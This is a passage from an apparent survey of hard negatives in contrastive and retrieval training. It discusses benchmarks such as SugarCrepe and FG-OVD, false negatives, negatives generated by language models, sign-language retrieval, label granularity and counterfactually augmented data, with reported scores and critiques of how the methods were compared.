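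Training on negated captions gave an even more lopsided result. Accuracy on the older negation test rose from 61.2 to 99.5 percent, while every SugarCrepe score changed by less than one point. A model could do this well on the older test by rejecting any caption that contained "no" or "not". SugarCrepe has no negation questions, so it doesn't test whether the model also learned what negation means.

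These results fit the prediction about easy giveaways. The hard negatives were meant to remove one shortcut but introduced another. Using the new shortcut raised scores on the older tests because their false captions had the same flaws as those used in training.

Training on more ordinary data had not solved the problem either. The best CLIP model that Hsieh and colleagues tested scored 96.9 percent when the false caption named a different object. When the false caption swapped two objects, people scored 99 percent but no model scored above 67.5 percent, although some had trained on billions of captioned images.

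### Hard negatives that are accidentally true

Newer methods produce larger gains, at least on their own tests. *FG-CLIP* (2025) trains a model on detailed captions and on descriptions of particular image regions. On FG-OVD, a test of matching objects with detailed descriptions, adding a loss for hard negatives raised accuracy from 24.5 to 46.1 percent on the hard questions, from 47.1 to 66.6 percent on the medium ones, and from 49.5 to 68.7 percent on the easy ones.

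This comparison is useful because the version without the extra loss already had the detailed captions. But given SugarCrepe's findings, a large gain on a test with similar kinds of false description needs a text-only check before it counts as evidence of better vision.

Models can also improve without hard negatives. *β-CLIP* (2025), which uses none, matches images with text at several levels of detail and reports closing 55 percent of the gap between CLIP and FG-CLIP. Much of the missing detail may therefore be learnable from true descriptions, if training matches them with the image closely enough.

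Another problem is that some hard negatives, called false negatives, are in fact correct matches. For example, the caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" might be changed to "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa". If the child is a girl, both captions are true, but training penalises the model for matching the second one with the image.

Searching for the hardest negatives makes false negatives more likely. Suppose a collection of a million passages contains five that answer a question but that nobody has labelled as answers. A random negative has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being one of the five. But if a good retriever places all five in its top 20 unlabelled results, and training uses those 20 as negatives, a quarter of them are false. A better retriever can therefore supply worse training data. False negatives also have a large effect on training because the model rates them as very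 similar to the anchor.

In *FineGen*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent false negatives by checking each false caption against the image. One vision-language model agent changes a property such as colour or material, and another checks that the new caption is false but still plausible. A third corrects captions that fail. This method produced 99,970 false captions from 9,997 ImageNet pictures for about $100. People inspected 11,423 captions and shorter phrases, both true and false, and found errors in 3.3 percent.

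Kong and colleagues then trained CLIP on these captions. Its accuracy on the hard FG-OVD questions rose from 20.1 to 34.5 percent, and on the easy ones from 45.6 to 57.6 percent. The result does not show how much the checking helped, because they did not train a comparison model on unchecked captions. Some of the gain may also come from their training method, which breaks captions into smaller parts. They did not report whether a text-only model could pick out the false captions.

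Scores from different papers on this test are hard to compare. Kong and colleagues list FG-CLIP at 26.7 percent on the hard questions, but FG-CLIP's own paper reports 46.1 percent. Their claim to have beaten earlier methods therefore depends on which figure is right.

### Wrong answers to the same question

With text, researchers can make hard negatives without writing them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) aims to detect when a language model's answer is likely to be wrong. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. This requires judging whether two answers state the same fact.

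Ordinary sentence encoders are bad at distinguishing sentences that differ only in a key fact, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, and an encoder gave the original and changed versions an average similarity of 0.91.

To train a better encoder, they sampled several answers to each question from a Llama model and had another language model judge which were correct. Each training example combined two correct answers with an incorrect answer to the same question. If s<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between the two correct answers and s<sup>−</sup> is the similarity between a correct and an incorrect one, the loss is

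$$\max(0,\; s^{-}-s^{+}+0.2)$$

Suppose two correct answers have a similarity of 0.95. A wrong answer with a similarity of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.16, so training changes the encoder. An answer to an unrelated question with a similarity of 0.1 gives a loss of zero, so the encoder learns nothing more from that example, even if it still can't distinguish Paris from Madrid.

Hoche and colleagues compared four versions of the encoder. For each, they measured how well disagreement among 20 answers predicted whether the model's main answer was wrong. The score is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study, so guessing would give 0.5. The average covers 18 combinations of models and datasets, none of which they had used for training. The last two columns show two of the six datasets.

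| Encoder | Average | WebQuestions | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.705 |
| Trained on pairs of correct answers only | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.610 |
| Trained with answers to other questions as negatives | 0.705 | 0.618 | 0.697 |
| Trained with wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

Training only on pairs of correct answers lowered the average, probably because nothing stopped the encoder from making all answers more alike. Hard negatives gave the best result on all six datasets, and random negatives gave about a third as much improvement.

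The size of the encoder made little difference. Hoche and colleagues repeated the training with six encoders, and the averages ranged only from 0.750 to 0.759. Even the lowest was better than any encoder's average before training. This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons was the main limit on this task.

The scores measure fine discrimination only indirectly, because an encoder could get better at flagging wrong answers either by separating contradictions or by grouping differently worded versions of the same answer. The design does avoid a flaw of the swapped captions, since the correct and incorrect answers came from the same language model and the encoder could not easily separate them by style.

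### Negatives that a model recognises by their style

That flaw returns when a language model writes only the negatives. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to find passages that answer a question, and compared two sources of hard negatives. Mined negatives were real passages that ranked highly in a word-matching search but had not been labelled as answers. Generated negatives were passages written by a language model, which was told to make them similar to the right passage without answering the question.

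The table shows NDCG@10 scores on four collections. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the retriever ranks relevant passages in its top ten results.

| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Mined, with redesigned generated ones | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

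Training on generated negatives alone ruined the retriever's performance. If a language model writes every negative and every right answer comes from a real collection, the retriever can reduce its loss by learning to recognise the language model's style. This doesn't help in use, where all the passages are real.

Zhang and colleagues followed the mixed training step by step. At first, the retriever gave each generated negative slightly more probability than each mined one. Late in training, it gave a generated negative less than half a percent of the probability it gave a mined one. By then the generated passages had become easy to reject, but the mined ones were still hard.

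If that were all, the generated negatives would have done no harm after the early stages. Zhang and colleagues report that the gradients from these negatives (the size and direction of their effect on the retriever's weights) stayed large but became less and less related to relevance. This is surprising, because in a contrastive loss a negative's gradient should shrink as the model gives it a lower probability. The size of the late gradients may therefore depend on how the researchers measured them. The lower scores on three of the four collections are better evidence that the generated negatives did harm.

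Some of the passages were also poor negatives for reasons other than style. Many were off topic or gave only general background. The better ones stayed on topic and changed a specific fact, such as a name or date.

The redesigned method first lists what a passage must contain to answer the question, then generates passages that fail one of these requirements. It also adds a term to the loss that makes generated passages harder to recognise as a group. The method scored 1.0 to 3.0 points higher than mined negatives alone. Generated negatives can evidently help, but this gain is much smaller than the drop in scores when the simple method failed.

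### Signs that look alike

A negative is hard when the model has trouble distinguishing it from the correct match. *Semantic Hardness Is Not Visual Hardness* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that match sign-language videos with written captions. In German Sign Language, the signs for "Europe" and "October" look similar. A method that chooses negatives by word meaning would replace "Europe" with "Scandinavia", whose sign looks quite different, so the model would learn little from the comparison.

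Lee and colleagues instead replaced words with others whose signs looked alike to a trained model. They compared this method with three that choose replacement words using only text. The coarse test was to find the right caption for a video in the ordinary test set. The fine test was to pick the right caption from a set that also held 40 copies of it, each with one word changed. The table shows the percentage of times that each of two systems ranked the right caption first.

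| Source of hard negatives | CiCo: fine | CiCo: coarse | GFSLT-VLP: fine | GFSLT-VLP: coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 70.1 | 16.8 | 69.4 |
| FastText (text only) | 33.8 | 67.0 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 25.6 | 63.6 | 29.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (text only) | 30.7 | 67.6 | 37.7 | 66.6 |
| Similar-looking signs | 39.4 | 67.8 | 49.1 | 67.4 |

Every kind of hard negative improved the fine score and lowered the coarse one. The similar-looking signs improved the fine score most and lowered the coarse score by 2.0 to 2.3 points. The text-based negatives lowered the coarse score by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The advantage over GPT-4o-mini on the coarse test was less than one point, or about five captions in a test set of 642, so it may be due to chance.

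The fine test also favours Lee and colleagues' method. They included only words whose signs had a lookalike by their own measure, and their method supplied ten of the 40 false captions. The other methods also supplied ten each, but the sign-based captions were the hardest, so a model trained on similar ones could improve its score the most. A test with lookalikes chosen by fluent signers would be more convincing.

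The losses on coarse tasks are consistent with the trade-off between colour and shape. Lee and colleagues found that the score for retrieving a video by its caption fell from 69.2 to 65.0 percent when training used captions with only one changed word, but only to 68.1 percent with two changed words. The closest comparisons therefore seem to reduce coarse performance the most.

Introducing hard negatives gradually may reduce these problems. In *Aligning by Misaligning* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a sampler avoids the most confusing captions early in training and favours them later. Ye and colleagues argue that training on borderline cases from the start is unstable. Their sampler measures difficulty by how much more similar the image is to a non-matching caption than to its own. False negatives would also score highly on this measure, so the sampler would delay them but not remove them.

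### Finer labels

Finer labels can make a network's loss depend on the same distinctions without specially made comparisons. Suppose that a network recognises gulls perfectly but gives each of five equally common gull species a probability of 1/5. If the label is just "gull", its loss on every gull is zero, so it has nothing more to learn from them. Labels that name the species raise that loss to ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

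In Xue and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-100, a network trained on broad labels learned some of the finer categories and then lost them. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) studied networks that first learn from fine labels and then move to a task with broader ones. Networks first trained on the finest labels of a large version of ImageNet did better on the standard version than networks first trained on broader labels.

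They also proved that, for data with a certain hierarchical structure, a network trained on broad labels learns mainly the common, easy features of a class, while one trained on finer labels also learns rarer features. These help on images where the common features are weak or missing. But the benefit depends on choosing a suitable level of detail and a meaningful hierarchy. If gulls were split into arbitrary groups, for example, the network could only memorize which group each picture belongs to.

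The most familiar evidence that fine labels work is that networks trained on species labels can distinguish many birds that differ only in small details of plumage or beak. Other networks with the same kinds of encoder confuse things that differ much more obviously, so those failures can't be explained by a general inability to represent small differences. However, a network that names the species correctly may not have used these details, because species also differ in habitat and the network can use the background, as in the Waterbirds dataset.

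A label's wording can matter as much as its precision. In *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery*, Sastry, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tested how well several models classify living things at each level of the biological hierarchy. In one comparison, CLIP named the species correctly 52.1 percent of the time but the genus only 4.9 percent, even though the genus is the broader category. The researchers had given CLIP common names for species, which people often use in captions, but taxonomic names for the other levels. CLIP could apparently make finer distinctions than its genus score suggests, but had not learned the words for the broader groups.

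Sastry and colleagues also trained models with hard negatives taken from the hierarchy. At each level, the negative is a wrong label that shares all the higher groups with the right one, so a model might have to tell apart two species of the same genus. They tested the models on finding the right taxonomic labels for pictures of 10,000 species. The table shows precision, the share of retrieved labels that were right, and recall, the share of right labels that were retrieved. Both trained models started from BioCLIP and used these hard negatives.

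| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, without further training | 0.115 | 0.153 |
| Trained with an earlier objective (Radial Embeddings) | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| Trained with the new objective | 0.386 | 0.405 |

Hard negatives and fine labels brought only a small improvement with the earlier objective. The new objective also trains the model to keep the levels of the hierarchy in order, and it adjusts the image encoder, which the original version of the earlier method leaves fixed. Either change could explain the larger gain. Test scores depend on how well a model captures the relations between levels as well as how well it tells similar species apart, so they don't measure fine discrimination alone.

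### Minimal pairs as training data

Minimal pairs make the decisive detail more explicit than labels do, because everything else stays the same. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to edit film reviews just enough to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive. They did the same for sentence pairs in natural language inference, where the edits changed the label. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and relied less on irrelevant cues such as a film's genre.

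The data view explains this well. If horror films usually get bad reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. Once every review has an edited partner with the same genre and the opposite label, the word appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. Reweighting groups has a similar effect, but someone must name the cue first. An editor who changes only the opinion breaks the label's link with every cue left unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed.

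Later results were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman compared training on edited sentence pairs with training on the same amount of ordinary data. Models trained on the edited pairs generalised no better to other datasets and were sometimes less robust. Higher scores on edited test items can therefore overstate what a model has learned, as NegCLIP's scores on the older caption tests did.

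Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Edits teach a model to use the features the editors changed, but can discourage it from using valid features they left unchanged. Suppose editors always reverse a review's sentiment by changing its adjectives, so "a great film" becomes "a terrible film". A sentence such as "I left after twenty minutes" may remain in both versions. It then appears equally often with positive and negative labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, although in an ordinary review it would be good evidence that the writer disliked the film.
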